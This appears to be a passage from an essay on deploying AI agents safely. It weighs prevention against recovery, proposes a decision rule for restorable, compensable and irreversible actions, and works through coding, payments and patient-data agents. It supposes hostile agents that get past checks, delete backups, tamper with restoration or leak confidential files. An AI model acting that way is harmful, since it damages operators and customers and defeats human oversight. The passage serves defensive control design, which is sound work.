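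miclchen replies that making more actions reversible leaves a hostile agent with fewer options and gives monitors less to watch. That is plausible, but the post acknowledges that someone needs to demonstrate it. It proposes testing monitoring and reversibility separately and then together against an agent that is trying to do harm. Until there are such results, operators shouldn't assume that a reversible environment makes a hostile agent safe.

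### What divides the two sides

Much of this disagreement is about facts that vary between deployments, so each side can be right about different agents.

The most important factor is how much of the possible harm is irreversible, and the available figures don't measure it. miclchen cites an Anthropic study that found that most agent actions through the company's API were low-risk and reversible. The draft registry in *Can You Undo It?* labels as irreversible more than half of the tools that change something. The study counts actions and the registry counts tools, but neither weights them by harm. An agent could make 10,000 reversible edits and one disastrous disclosure, and nearly all the harm would come from the disclosure.

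The sides also tend to imagine damage at different speeds. If an agent corrupts 40 addresses a minute, a quick response saves most of them. If it finishes in nine seconds, no person can respond in time to limit the damage, and recovery depends on whether a good copy exists. Fast damage is therefore a reason to improve restoration when the data is recoverable and prevention when it isn't.

The value of a recovery system also depends on whether it is more likely to fail when prevention fails. Suppose prevention fails for 1% of harmful actions and recovery fails 5% of the time. If these failures are independent, only 0.05% of harmful actions cause lasting damage. But if any action that gets past prevention can also delete the backups, the figure could be as high as 1%. Advocates and critics will therefore reach very different conclusions about the same agent if they disagree about whether its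 credentials also give access to the backups.

### A decision rule by type of action

A single primary metric for the whole deployment would hide these differences. It makes more sense to choose the measure that governs each type of action:

| Type of action | Governing measure | When the agent may act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Speed and completeness of recovery | Drills meet the target and preserve later work |
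| Compensable | The loss that remains after compensation | The total stays within a preset budget |
| Irreversible | The share of harmful attempts stopped beforehand, and how much the agent can reach | Never without explicit authorization |

The permissions follow the policies that *Can You Undo It?* suggests for R0 to R4, and the rule adds the evidence an operator should have before relying on them. Actions that are hard to recover from, including changes to access, should stay grouped with irreversible actions. Every type of action still needs some prevention and some recovery, but good results on another measure shouldn't make up for failing the governing one.

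An action should count as restorable only if someone has tested the restoration and the agent can't interfere with it. *Can You Undo It?* likewise argues that the existence of an undo command isn't enough to justify autonomy.

Severe harm can justify an exception to the rule. A hospital might restore its medication records perfectly within an hour, but a patient could receive the wrong drug in the meantime. Restoring the records wouldn't undo the patient's injury, so prevention should take priority over recovery for any action that could cause such harm.

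The rule also uses people's attention better than requiring approval for every action would. Shi and DiFranzo argue that constant requests lead to fatigue and careless consent, and that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs before it runs. An operator can give irreversible actions that review if it doesn't also ask people to approve every draft and file edit.

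#### A coding agent

A coding agent that edits its own branch, a separate line of work in version control, is the easiest case. Its edits can be undone, so the operator can let it work freely as long as recovery is fast and complete. A person then reviews the changes before merging them into the shared code.

That review can come too late for some of the agent's other actions. Shi and DiFranzo give as examples tests that have already called outside services and a command that has exposed a secret. The rule puts such actions under prevention even though they are part of the same coding task. Publishing a release also belongs there. If the only version history is on the agent's own machine, even ordinary edits don't count as restorable.

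#### A payments agent

A payments agent needs all three measures. A transfer between two of the company's own accounts is usually restorable, a customer refund is compensable, and a transfer to a stranger abroad may be irreversible.

For refunds, the operator has to turn an acceptable loss into a spending limit. The retailer recovered 60% of its wrong refunds, so it loses 40 cents of each dollar it wrongly refunds. If it can accept losing $1,000 in an episode, it could let $2,500 in refunds go out before reviewing them, enough for 41 refunds of $60.

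But those refunds went to ordinary customers by mistake. If a fraudster had directed them, the retailer might recover nothing, so a safer limit is $1,000, or 16 refunds. At its normal rate of five refunds a minute, the agent would reach that limit in just over three minutes. A person couldn't keep up, so the retailer would need software to check each refund against the original order before it went out. The limit also has to cover all the retailer's agents together, since ten agents with $1,000 each could lose $10,000.

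#### An agent handling confidential data

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to summarize patients' files. If the agent opens the wrong file, the clinic can still recover as long as nothing has left the system. Zhai and colleagues note that an operator can always roll back an agent's context, the information it is currently working with, by deleting the later part. The clinic can't erase what a person has learned from a file they received. Recovery time should therefore count for very little in deciding whether to let the agent send files, although fast containment would still limit how many files it could leak.

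Under the rule, prevention is the deciding measure here, but it is hard to prove. Even if the clinic's checks stopped all 299 leaks in testing, we could be 95% confident only that they stop at least 99% of similar leaks. If the agent attempted 200 wrong disclosures a year, two could still get through.

The clinic should therefore also limit which files the agent can open. An agent with access to only 50 patients' files can leak no more than those 50, however long it takes someone to notice.
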